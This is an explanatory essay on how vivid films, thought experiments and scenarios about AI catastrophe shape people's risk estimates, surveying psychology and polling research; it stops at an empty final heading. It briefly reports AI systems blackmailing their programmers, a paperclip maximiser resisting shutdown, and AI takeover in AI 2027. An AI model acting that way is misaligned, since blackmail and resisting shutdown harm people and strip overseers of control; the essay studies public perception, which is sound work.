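# How vivid depictions of AI catastrophe affect what people believe about the risk

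## What is being asked and how beliefs about AI catastrophe are measured

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction, mass death or a permanent loss of human control. No one has lived through such a catastrophe, so people learn about the idea second-hand through films, news stories, thought experiments, talks and courses. Much of this material is vivid, meaning concrete, emotional and easy to picture rather than abstract or statistical. Psychologists and pollsters have begun to study whether such material changes how likely people think a catastrophe is. Few studies so far look at AI specifically, and much of the evidence comes from older research on other dangers, such as nuclear war and climate change.

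*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is a documentary that Focus Features released in cinemas on 27 March 2026. Its co-director Daniel Roher, a father-to-be, sets out to understand the world his child is about to inherit. Suppose a viewer would have put her p(doom), her stated probability that AI leads to catastrophe, at 5% before the film and puts it at 20% afterwards. People usually give a p(doom) without a fixed definition of catastrophe or a date.

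Several things could explain those fifteen points. She may have learned something new: according to an Associated Press report on WTOP, the film includes accounts of generative AI blackmailing its programmers. She may be frightened, and the fear may have affected her estimate. She may find a catastrophe easier to picture now and take that ease as a sign that it is likely. Or her belief may not have changed, and she gives a higher number because she guesses that the researcher wants one. This is called a demand effect. Her answer would look the same in every case, and more than one explanation may apply.

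Campaigners care about the difference because they want to know what persuades people. Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and appears in the film, told the Associated Press of hopes that it would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They worry that Hollywood's killer robots and machine apocalypses may lead audiences to see AI takeover as no more real than superhero villains.

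Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that even asking about extinction in a survey promotes the idea, and that speculation about the future draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction in an experiment, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The University of Zurich reported that people exposed to apocalyptic warnings stayed alert to present threats.

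### Vividness and information

Many experimenters use a definition of vividness from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016), a pooled analysis of 43 experiments, repeats it: vivid information catches attention and stirs the imagination because it engages the emotions, is concrete enough to call up pictures, and feels close in time, in space or to the senses. These qualities concern how information is presented. Information here means whatever bears on whether a claim is true, such as a fact, an argument or a report of what well-placed people believe. A researcher could present the blackmail episode as one line in a table of test results or as a re-enactment with actors and music, and the information would be much the same.

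Films can convey both information and emotion. More than 40 people gave on-camera interviews for *The AI Doc*, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of its producers, Ted Tremper, says the film assumes no knowledge of the subject, and another, Diane Becker, promises "an emotional ride". A viewer who raises her estimate of the risk after watching is therefore not necessarily mistaken. If she had assumed that only novelists took the danger seriously, hearing people who build the systems discuss it may be a good reason to raise her estimate. The film also includes optimistic predictions about medicine and creativity, so someone who came in expecting certain doom could sensibly lower their estimate.

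The claim that a vivid scene distorts beliefs is stronger when the scene adds pictures and music but no evidence about the probability, and estimates rise anyway. Even then, if readers abandon a dry text halfway, people given a vivid version with the same content may change their estimates more because they took in more of the argument. Blondé and Girandola describe research on both sides. Some psychologists hold that vivid messages persuade to the extent that they get people thinking about the content, while others hold that vivid details distract from it.

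Framing is a broader term than vividness. It means presenting the same subject with a different emphasis, wording or context. An editor can frame AI as an arms race or as a medical breakthrough without using vivid language.

### Probability, worry, priority and policy support

Researchers and journalists often fail to distinguish four things that a film might change: how likely people think a catastrophe is, how much they worry about it, how high they rank it among other problems, and which policies they support.

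| Question | Before the film | After the film |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5% | 20% |
| Worry about AI, from 1 (none) to 5 (constant) | 4 | 3 |
| Place of AI among ten national problems | 6th | 6th |
| A halt to the development of more powerful AI | Supports | Opposes |

These answers are consistent. The arguments raised her probability, but her worry eased because a vague dread became a problem that she could see people working on. AI stays in sixth place because her rent and her mother's hospital care still come first, and she turned against a halt because she now thinks rival countries would carry on regardless. A researcher would report that the film alarmed her if they had asked only about probability, and that it calmed her if they had asked only about worry.

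People's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are judgements that depend on what counts as the bad outcome, by when, and under which assumptions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard talk how probable it was that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They set no date, told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,407 American adults in June 2023 and asked for a percentage chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. The two questions differ in outcome, date and response format.

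People who give a p(doom) in conversation usually leave out these details. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with the view of Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, that the probability is effectively zero. Different definitions of doom can't explain a gap that large, but they may partly explain smaller ones. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for outcomes ranging from people weaponising AI to systems slipping out of human control. It also reports that 10% can be laboratory shorthand for enormous uncertainty, so the same figure can come from someone who has no idea and from someone who has worked through an argument step by step.

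**Worry** is a feeling, and it is only loosely related to judgements of risk. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between how much people worried about a hazard and how risky they rated it. Opinion on AI looks similar. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities estimated that 56% of American adults worried about AI "only a little bit" or not at all, but respondents on average agreed that it poses significant danger (1.2 on a scale from −3 to +3).

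**Priority** is about which problems people think should come first, and their answers depend heavily on whether they have to choose. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while 68% worried at most a little about AI in their daily lives. Respondents could agree without ranking any other problem lower. Trippenbach and colleagues report that when people in five countries had to weigh AI against other problems in June 2025, they placed it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

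Experts' answers also depend on the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, covers 24 risks. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when the experts picked their top three concerns but twentieth for severity, though only experts in a given risk rated its severity.

**Policy support** is support for a particular measure, which has its own drawbacks. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who call AI risk a global priority may not back specific policies, and that others may back the policies without sharing that view. Polls from autumn 2026 incidentally support this. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards. Most respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* worried that AI would act on its own to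 harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI altogether. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two-thirds wanted more regulation of AI, though Americans rank it behind inflation as a priority.

The four do influence one another. *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction* (Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther, 2000) surveyed 122 members of a professional society for risk analysis and 150 non-experts. Worry largely explained why some people wanted more action than others, and people's probability judgements had a large effect on their worry. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) found that worry mattered much more than judged probability in how much people would pay for insurance. When the odds were vague, making the loss a thousand times more likely hardly changed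 the amount they would pay. Neither study was about AI, and buying insurance is quite different from supporting a law. But if the pattern carries over, a frightening film could increase demand for action without changing p(doom).

Some measures fit none of the four. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asks people to name three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, and counts those who mention AI, robots or computers as "aware". A film could raise that count just by reminding people of AI.

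### Means, medians and tails

In an invented example, five people give their p(doom) before watching a film: 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people, here 20%. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, here 5%. A threshold share is the fraction of people whose estimate exceeds a stated level. For a level of 50%, it is one in five. The table adds two ways the film might have changed their answers.

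| | Estimates | Mean | Median | Share above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 2, 5, 12, 80 | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| After, if everyone rises by ten points | 11, 12, 15, 22, 90 | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| After, if one person rises by fifty points | 1, 2, 5, 62, 80 | 30% | 5% | 40% |

The mean rises by ten points whether the film changes everyone's beliefs slightly or one viewer's drastically, so reporting only the mean would not show which had happened.

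Real answers are similarly lopsided. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, the mean estimate of extinction by 2100 was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. Among the AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%. Of these researchers, 38% gave at least 10%, a threshold share with a lower cutoff.

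The tail of opinion consists of the people in a group whose estimates are far above the rest. In the table, the tail is the person at 80%, plus a second person in the bottom row.

A person's tail of outcomes is the probability they give to the most extreme outcomes, such as extinction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 64% of the researchers gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so even a fairly hopeful person can have a tail of outcomes without being near the tail of opinion.

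### Randomised experiments and before-and-after studies

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who sees the material. A researcher could recruit a thousand volunteers, toss a coin to assign each one to either *The AI Doc* or a nature documentary of the same length, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment spreads anxious, well-read and sceptical people roughly evenly across the two groups. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the researcher can attribute the difference to the film. However, random assignment does not remove demand effects, because people who have just watched a film about AI can guess the purpose of a question about AI more easily than people who have watched a nature documentary.

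This experiment also would not show which part of the film caused any change in belief. To isolate the effect of vividness, researchers need to give both groups the same arguments and vary only how vividly they are presented. Blondé and Girandola included only experiments that had randomly assigned people to a more or a less vivid version of a message, such as photographs or scientific diagrams, or personal stories or statistics. Vividness is seldom the only difference, since an experimenter who replaces a statistic with a story also removes information. Perhaps partly for that reason, some researchers have found that vividness helps persuasion, while others have found that it harms it or makes no difference.

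A before-and-after study surveys the same people twice, often with no comparison group. Kestin and Soares ran one on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then led a conversation of about 35 minutes that included counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of the roughly 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys.

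This design has an advantage over an experiment that questions people only at the end, because it records which individuals changed their answers and in which direction. It does not show what the same people would have answered after a different talk, or after an hour's reflection with no talk. The 89 people had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title and to fill in two forms. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue that something is dangerous may feel social pressure to report a higher risk. Their polling was anonymous, which reduces that pressure but does not remove it.

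## Psychological theories of how vivid material changes judged risk

Suppose the viewer sincerely raised her estimate of the risk from 5% to 20%, rather than guessing what the researcher wanted to hear. Psychologists have several theories of how a film could do this, and they differ on what else should change. Under some, her worry could rise while her estimate stays at 5%, and under others she could leave the cinema less concerned than when she went in.

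### The availability heuristic

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to recall or imagine than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to think of.

In one of their experiments, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 of the 152 people chose first for most of them. Words that start with K come to mind more easily than words with K as the third letter.

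No one can recall an AI catastrophe, so people have to imagine one. How easily people can imagine something seems to affect how common or likely they think it is. In one experiment, people estimated how many paths run through each of two grids of crosses. Both grids have 512 paths, but the median estimate was 40 for the grid with short, easily pictured paths and 18 for the other.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge how likely a one-off event is by trying to think of a story that leads from the present to the event. If no reasonable story comes to mind, the event seems impossible or very unlikely. If many do, or if one is compelling, it seems probable. A researcher might ask a viewer how likely AI catastrophe is before and after she watches a film about it. Before the film, she can't think of a way software could kill everyone, and says 5%. The film gives her a story that comes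 to mind at once when the researcher asks again, and she takes that ease as a sign that the catastrophe is likely. She presumably worries more too.

Tversky and Kahneman add that a compelling scenario can make it harder to think of others, especially ones with different endings. If so, a viewer who can no longer picture AI going well might jump to a 90% estimate of catastrophe. The effect may also be brief, as when a driver is alarmed for a while after passing an overturned car. It should be small among people who have pictured AI catastrophes for years. A vivid film about AI curing cancer should also make that outcome seem more likely.

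Tversky and Kahneman write that many readers must have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seemed more likely after they saw one vividly portrayed in a film. They were appealing to readers' experience, whereas their ten experiments all used questions with a correct answer. Later psychologists tested the idea more directly by asking people to imagine events.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applied this research to human extinction in a 2008 essay, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. He warns that people can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Those who rely on memory will tend to underestimate it, because nobody remembers an extinction. Similarly, Tversky and Kahneman quote a study of flood plains in which recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that people thought worth worrying about.

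Detailed stories tend to seem more likely than they are. Each added detail makes a story less probable, because more things have to happen, but can also make it more believable. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky suggests that people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a Chinese attack with nanotechnology than for a defence against such an attack from any source, though the defence would cover more cases.

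A film could therefore improve the estimate of someone who had never taken extinction seriously but worsen that of someone who treats the plot as a forecast. Yudkowsky also cautions against using knowledge of biases to dismiss unwelcome conclusions. Whether 20% is too high depends on facts about AI, not on the viewer's psychology.

### Risk as feelings and probability neglect

According to Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, people respond to a danger in two ways. They assess how likely and how bad it is, and they have feelings about it, such as fear or dread. How vividly they picture the outcome strongly affects their feelings but has little effect on their assessment. Their feelings can therefore differ from their assessment, as when people who know that plane crashes are rare are still terrified of flying.

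Feelings also respond very little to probability. Loewenstein and colleagues describe experiments in which volunteers waited through a countdown to a possible painful electric shock. Their heart rate and skin conductance depended on how strong a shock they expected, but not on how likely it was, unless the probability was zero. One explanation is that a mental image looks the same whatever the odds. Someone who pictures an empty city may feel much the same dread whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20%.

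On this theory, the film's frightening images make the viewer sleep badly, but she may still put the probability of catastrophe at 5%. That would fit Sjöberg's finding that worry and judged risk are only weakly correlated.

Loewenstein and colleagues think feelings can also change people's risk estimates. They cite an experiment in which people who had read sad newspaper articles gave higher risk estimates for various causes of death, such as floods and disease, than people who had read happy ones. This suggests a way to tell the theories apart. The film should mainly raise estimates for AI if it works by making an AI catastrophe easier to imagine, but it should also raise estimates for floods if it works by worsening the viewer's mood. People also discount a feeling when they attribute it to something irrelevant, so a viewer who blames her unease on the soundtrack may not change her estimate.

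In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that when emotions are intense, people concentrate on the bad outcome and pay little attention to how likely it is. He distinguishes this from availability, in which people do try to judge how likely something is but answer an easier question instead.

His main evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10.

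Sunstein's own experiment was less conclusive. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and some students read a gruesome description of the cancer. The tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173% among students given the plain version and by 81% among those given the gruesome one. The difference between these two increases was not statistically significant.

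Both experiments measured how much people would pay, and the experimenters told them the odds. Someone who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock presumably still believes that the chance is 1%. Probability neglect could explain why worry mattered so much in the insurance study by Schade and colleagues, and a film about AI might also lead viewers to neglect probability. It is less clear how frightened people respond when they have to estimate the odds themselves in a survey, but some may pick a number that expresses how they feel.

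Sunstein also reports that in experiments on insurance against unlikely losses, people tended either to treat the risk as zero and pay almost nothing or to pay far more than the expected loss. If estimates of AI risk follow a similar pattern, a film might greatly change a few people's estimates instead of slightly changing everyone's. This is an extrapolation, because willingness to pay is not a probability estimate.

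The economist Kip Viscusi gave people conflicting information about a risk, some of it from government and some from industry. Participants gave more weight to the alarming information, whichever source it came from. A debate about AI could therefore raise concern even if both sides get equal time.

### Absorption in a story

Many films about AI have a plot and characters instead of an explicit argument. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied the effects of transportation, their term for becoming absorbed in a story. An absorbed reader's attention, mental images and feelings all focus on the story, and the reader has more trouble recalling facts that contradict it.

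Absorption in a story could change beliefs in three ways. Absorbed readers may be less inclined to argue with the story, its events may feel more like personal experience, and readers may be influenced by characters they like. For example, a viewer gripped by a film about a rogue AI may not question how it gets the electricity it needs. She may then accept some of the film's assumptions and give a higher estimate of the risk.

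In one experiment, 97 students read a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. They then answered questions about how often such killings happen and rated how absorbed they had been in the story. The more absorbed half thought violence somewhat more common, scoring 11.35 on an index made from two eight-option questions, against 10.26 for the rest.

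This is a correlation, and people who already think violence is common may find such a story more absorbing. Green and Brock tested this by asking 50 people about their beliefs weeks before they read the story, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. However, the changes in belief that Green and Brock report concern psychiatric patients and whether the world is just, not how common violence is. A later experiment with a different story is better evidence of cause and effect, because instructions that made readers less absorbed also weakened the beliefs that the story implied.

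The evidence on counter-argument is more indirect. Highly absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the text, as one would expect if they were reading less critically. But when students in the first experiment wrote down their thoughts, they mostly wrote reactions such as "Horrifying", which Green and Brock could not classify as for or against anything.

Green and Appel's (2024) review describes how absorption in a story varies with the person, the text and the situation. A film should therefore affect viewers' risk estimates unevenly, and a few deeply absorbed viewers could move to extreme estimates while most of the audience barely changes theirs. The ending may also matter, because absorbed viewers who see the heroes switch the machine off in time may come to believe that someone would always do so in reality.

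### Reasons to expect little change, or a fall

In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory research on vividness and concluded, as quoted by Blondé and Girandola, that the effect is "weak if existent at all". Blondé and Girandola also describe two later experiments in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, although these messages changed their attitudes no more than dull ones did. This may be why both the makers and the critics of frightening films are so sure that the films persuade people.

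Blondé and Girandola's own analysis is more favourable to vividness. On average, vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than dull ones, which puts the average person in the vivid group above about 62% of the dull group. The effect on intentions to act was 0.39. When they removed studies with unusual results, the figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22. The effect on attitudes was also weaker for negative topics, and AI catastrophe is one. Most of the studies concerned health or advertising, and the analysis did not cover judged probability, so even a reliable effect on attitudes might not carry over to how likely people think an AI catastrophe is.

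Vividness can also backfire. *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1986) attributes the mixed results of vividness experiments to the thoughts that vivid material prompts. A robot with glowing red eyes may remind one viewer of a real warning and another of a toy.

Laboratory studies could also understate the effect of vividness in ordinary life, because volunteers read the dull version when an experimenter asks them to, whereas most people would never open a technical report on AI risk.

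A fictional danger may influence viewers even when they know a screenwriter made it up. Green and Brock presented the mall story to some students as a newspaper report and to others as magazine fiction, and the label had almost no effect on absorption or beliefs. Among the 63 students who remembered the label correctly, those who had read the story as fiction thought violence was more common than those who had read it as news.

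But a stabbing in a mall is believable whether it is labeled fact or fiction. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004), 152 students read about a gay man at a college fraternity reunion, and those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed in it. Plausibility may therefore matter more than whether a story is true. If so, a realistic drama about an AI that takes over a power grid could affect beliefs about AI risk more than a film about robots from the future.

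**Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, people protect themselves from the fear of death by holding on to their self-esteem and worldview. When something reminds them that they will die, they push the thought away and defend what they already believe. Trippenbach and colleagues apply this to AI and argue that a message like "everyone dies" may get attention and then be dismissed. On this theory, the viewer might tell herself that the danger is remote and lower her estimate to 3%. Someone whose friends all expect a catastrophe might become more certain of it, so estimates could spread out in both directions.

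In Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. This fits the theory, but they offer two other explanations: people underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to relate AI takeover to their own lives. The test can't distinguish between these three explanations.

The theory's replication record is mixed. Burke, Martens and Faucher pooled 277 experiments in 2010 and found a moderate effect of reminders of death. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues tried to repeat a classic experiment on whether such reminders make Americans more defensive of their country. They found no effect among 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratory. Defenders of the theory replied that the effect appeared when they followed the project's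 original analysis plan more closely. Even if they are right, the experiment tested whether people defend their country, which is quite different from whether they lower their estimate of a danger.

Older research on fear gives more direct evidence of avoidance. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which visitors to a state fair watched films about smoking and lung cancer. Those who saw the most frightening film were less willing to have an X-ray, but they cut down more on smoking. A frightened audience may avoid learning more about a danger and still act to reduce it.

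### What each theory predicts

Few of these researchers made predictions about AI, so the entries below extend their theories to a viewer of a frightening film. The column on extreme estimates is the most speculative.

| Theory | Estimated probability | Worry | Extreme estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Rises, perhaps briefly | Probably rises | More, if one scenario crowds out the rest |
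| Risk as feelings | Unchanged, or rises along with estimates of other dangers | Rises | No clear prediction |
| Probability neglect | May not change | Rises | More, if people sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe" |
| Absorption | Rises among absorbed viewers | Rises among absorbed viewers | More, from a few absorbed viewers |
| Weak vividness effect | Little change | Little change | Little change |
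| Discounting of fiction | Little change if the plot seems unrealistic | Little lasting change | Little change |
| Terror management | Unchanged or falls | Falls, as people avoid the subject | More at both ends |

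## Experiments on imagined scenarios and thought experiments

If people judge an event likely when they find it easy to imagine, then picturing it should raise their estimates, even if they learn nothing new. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s by asking volunteers to imagine a future event and then to judge how likely it is.

### Imagined elections, illnesses and attacks

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Students who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely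 to predict that the team would reach a major bowl game, a postseason game for top teams, but they did not predict a better season record. This is odd because teams mostly reach bowl games by winning, though a single big game may be easier to picture than a season's record.

Carroll also asked some students to explain the result they had imagined, but their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. If the same holds for AI, a film that shows an empty city could raise estimates as much as one that also explains what happened to the people.

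Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, reprinted from 1985) describes an experiment in which students were told about an invented disease. Some read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. Students who tried to imagine the hard symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. They seem to have taken the difficulty of imagining the disease as a sign that they wouldn't get it. A campaigner who asks a sceptic to imagine how software could kill everyone, without helping them picture it, may therefore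 lower the sceptic's estimate of the risk.

A demand effect could explain some of these results, since a student who has just imagined a Carter victory can guess which answer the experimenter expects. Sherman and colleagues also describe a study in which homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe later. A demand effect is a weaker explanation there, because few people would pay for a subscription to please an experimenter. But imagining cable may have made the homeowners want it more without making them think any event was more probable.

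*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of such experiments, attributes the effect to how people imagine or explain an event. They temporarily assume that it is true and consider how well it fits what they know, which leaves them more confident in it. On this account, vividness isn't essential. A survey question such as "Suppose AI has wiped out humanity by 2100. How did it happen?" might raise estimates of the risk as much as a film does.

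More recent experiments have given less support to the idea that vividly imagining an event makes it seem more likely. For *A Terrible Future*, Bø and Wolff (2019) published their hypotheses and plan before collecting data from 277 people in Norway. One group vividly imagined being in a restaurant on a future holiday abroad and hearing explosions and gunfire. Another imagined the same attack on a past holiday, a third thought of three examples of future attacks in the abstract, and a control group did none of this. Everyone then rated the risk of six kinds of terror attack abroad from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.67 among people who had imagined the future attack and 2.64 in the control group. It was highest, at 3.05, among those who had thought about attacks in the abstract, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

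Bø and Wolff suggest that people already have such clear images of terrorism from the news that one more makes no difference. In *I Can See Clearly Now* (2020), they tried to test this with 170 psychology students, using floods and extreme temperatures. Imagining a personal episode, such as driving into a flooded road, again had no effect on perceived risk. They had expected floods to be harder to imagine than extreme temperatures, but the students found both equally easy, so the experiment could not show whether imagination matters more for unfamiliar dangers.

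Both experiments measured something slightly different from what Carroll measured. Participants in the terrorism study reported how they perceived "the risk" of an attack, which combines how likely it is with how bad it would be. Participants in the climate study judged how risky it is "if you experience" more floods, which assumes the floods will happen. Both samples were also sized to detect effects of about half a standard deviation, so the experiments could have missed smaller effects.

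In a preliminary survey of tourists in Bergen, Bø and Wolff found that people who could more easily imagine a climate event tended to think it more likely, with a correlation of 0.44. However, people may also find it easier to imagine what they already expect. The same problem affects the research on antinuclear activists that Fiske reviewed in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). Activists thought about nuclear war often and pictured it in concrete detail, with screaming people and miles of rubble. Some surveys found that they also considered it more likely, but the evidence was mixed. Fiske points out that activism might have the opposite effect, because people who believe they can prevent a war may think it less likely.

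Picturing an event can probably make it seem more likely, but perhaps not when people have already seen it many times on screen. A robot uprising may be as familiar as a terror attack. A slow loss of control to AI systems that run companies and governments is less familiar, so a vivid account of it might have more effect.

### Detailed stories and the conjunction fallacy

Films and scenarios usually depict a sequence of events, so people judging them are prone to the conjunction fallacy, in which an added detail makes a story seem more likely even though it can't make it more likely. If a story about AI has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

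In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman describe a test of 115 professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, although both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

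The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one is wrong. A good story may have misled the forecasters who read about Poland. Or the other forecasters may have overlooked a way for relations to break down, in which case 0.14% was too low. A reader of AI scenarios can give similarly inconsistent estimates. She might put the chance of any AI catastrophe at 5%, then put the chance of one detailed takeover story at 10%. She could fix this by lowering the second number or raising the first.

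### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a formula for how people judge the probability of one hypothesis, A, against an alternative, B:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

The support for an event is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. Two descriptions of the same event can have different support. Listing the ways an event could happen tends to raise its support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and draws attention to the rest. When Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen death, the average estimate for natural causes was 58%, but separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

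In an invented example, a survey asks for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. For one respondent, the support for a catastrophe is 1 and the support for no catastrophe is 9, in arbitrary units because only the ratio matters. Her estimate is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

Suppose the survey instead asks for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by escaping human control, by helping someone create a pandemic, or by setting off a nuclear war. For simplicity, assume these are the only three ways it could happen, so both questions are about the same event. Each route brings its own evidence to mind, with support of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Their total support is 2, so her estimate becomes 2 / (2 + 9), or 18%.

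A survey could also list ways for things to go well, such as engineers solving the safety problems, governments restricting the most dangerous systems, or progress stalling. If the list doubles the support for no catastrophe, her estimate returns to 10%.

| What the survey lists | Support for catastrophe | Support for no catastrophe | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Three routes to catastrophe | 2 | 9 | 18% |
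| Three routes to each outcome | 2 | 18 | 10% |

The 18% is an upper limit because, in the theory, the support for a list can be lower than the sum of the support for its items. Here the list's support could be anywhere from 1 to 2. *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (Sloman and colleagues, 2004) later showed that a list of atypical examples can lower estimates instead of raising them. A survey that mentions time-travelling robots might lower estimates of AI risk, much as hard-to-picture symptoms made a disease seem less likely.

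Experts make these mistakes too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts worked through detailed scenarios for political questions, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada. Some then gave probabilities that added up to more than one, even though the outcomes were mutually exclusive. The experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory, were the most prone to this error, although they were generally better forecasters. They could see how each scenario might come true, so they raised its probability without lowering the others enough.

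Researchers could run the same check on AI without knowing how AI will turn out. They could give people detailed stories of both catastrophe and success, then ask separately how likely a catastrophe is and how likely it is that none will happen. If someone's answers add up to 130%, at least one is too high.

### Thought experiments about AI

In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser, an extremely capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into paperclips and paperclip factories, and it prevents people from switching it off because that would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom used the example to argue that a very intelligent machine need not share human values, and that even a harmless-sounding goal can give it a reason to seize resources. The example isn't a forecast, and it provides no evidence about how likely anyone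 is to build such a machine.

In a thought experiment from Yudkowsky, someone asks an AI to put two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level on a plate, and to do nothing else. Making the copy would take biotechnology far beyond what exists, so an AI that could do it could also do enormous damage. Yudkowsky argues that engineers don't know how to make such a powerful system do one limited job and then stop.

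Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025 to give others a concrete picture of the future to criticise. It is far more detailed than the paperclip maximiser, and describes, often month by month, how AI companies automate their own research during a race between the United States and China. In one of its two endings, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the leading company slows down and people keep control of AI. Unlike that thought experiment, *AI 2027* makes dated predictions, so readers can check parts of it against events.

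No published experiment seems to have measured how the paperclip maximiser, the strawberry example or *AI 2027* affects readers' estimates of catastrophic AI risk. The paperclip maximiser is easy to picture, but people may find it too silly to take seriously. The strawberry example doesn't depict a disaster, so if it raises estimates, the argument is probably responsible. *AI 2027* is the most likely of the three to lead readers into the conjunction fallacy, though its second ending may also make a good outcome seem more likely.

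A reader may also come to see a scenario as plausible without thinking it probable. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* makes this distinction for climate change. It treats plausibility as depending partly on how well people can imagine a future and organise it into a story. After reading *AI 2027*, someone might be able to explain for the first time how humans could lose control of AI, but still put the chance of it at 2%.

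### Wilson's pilot study

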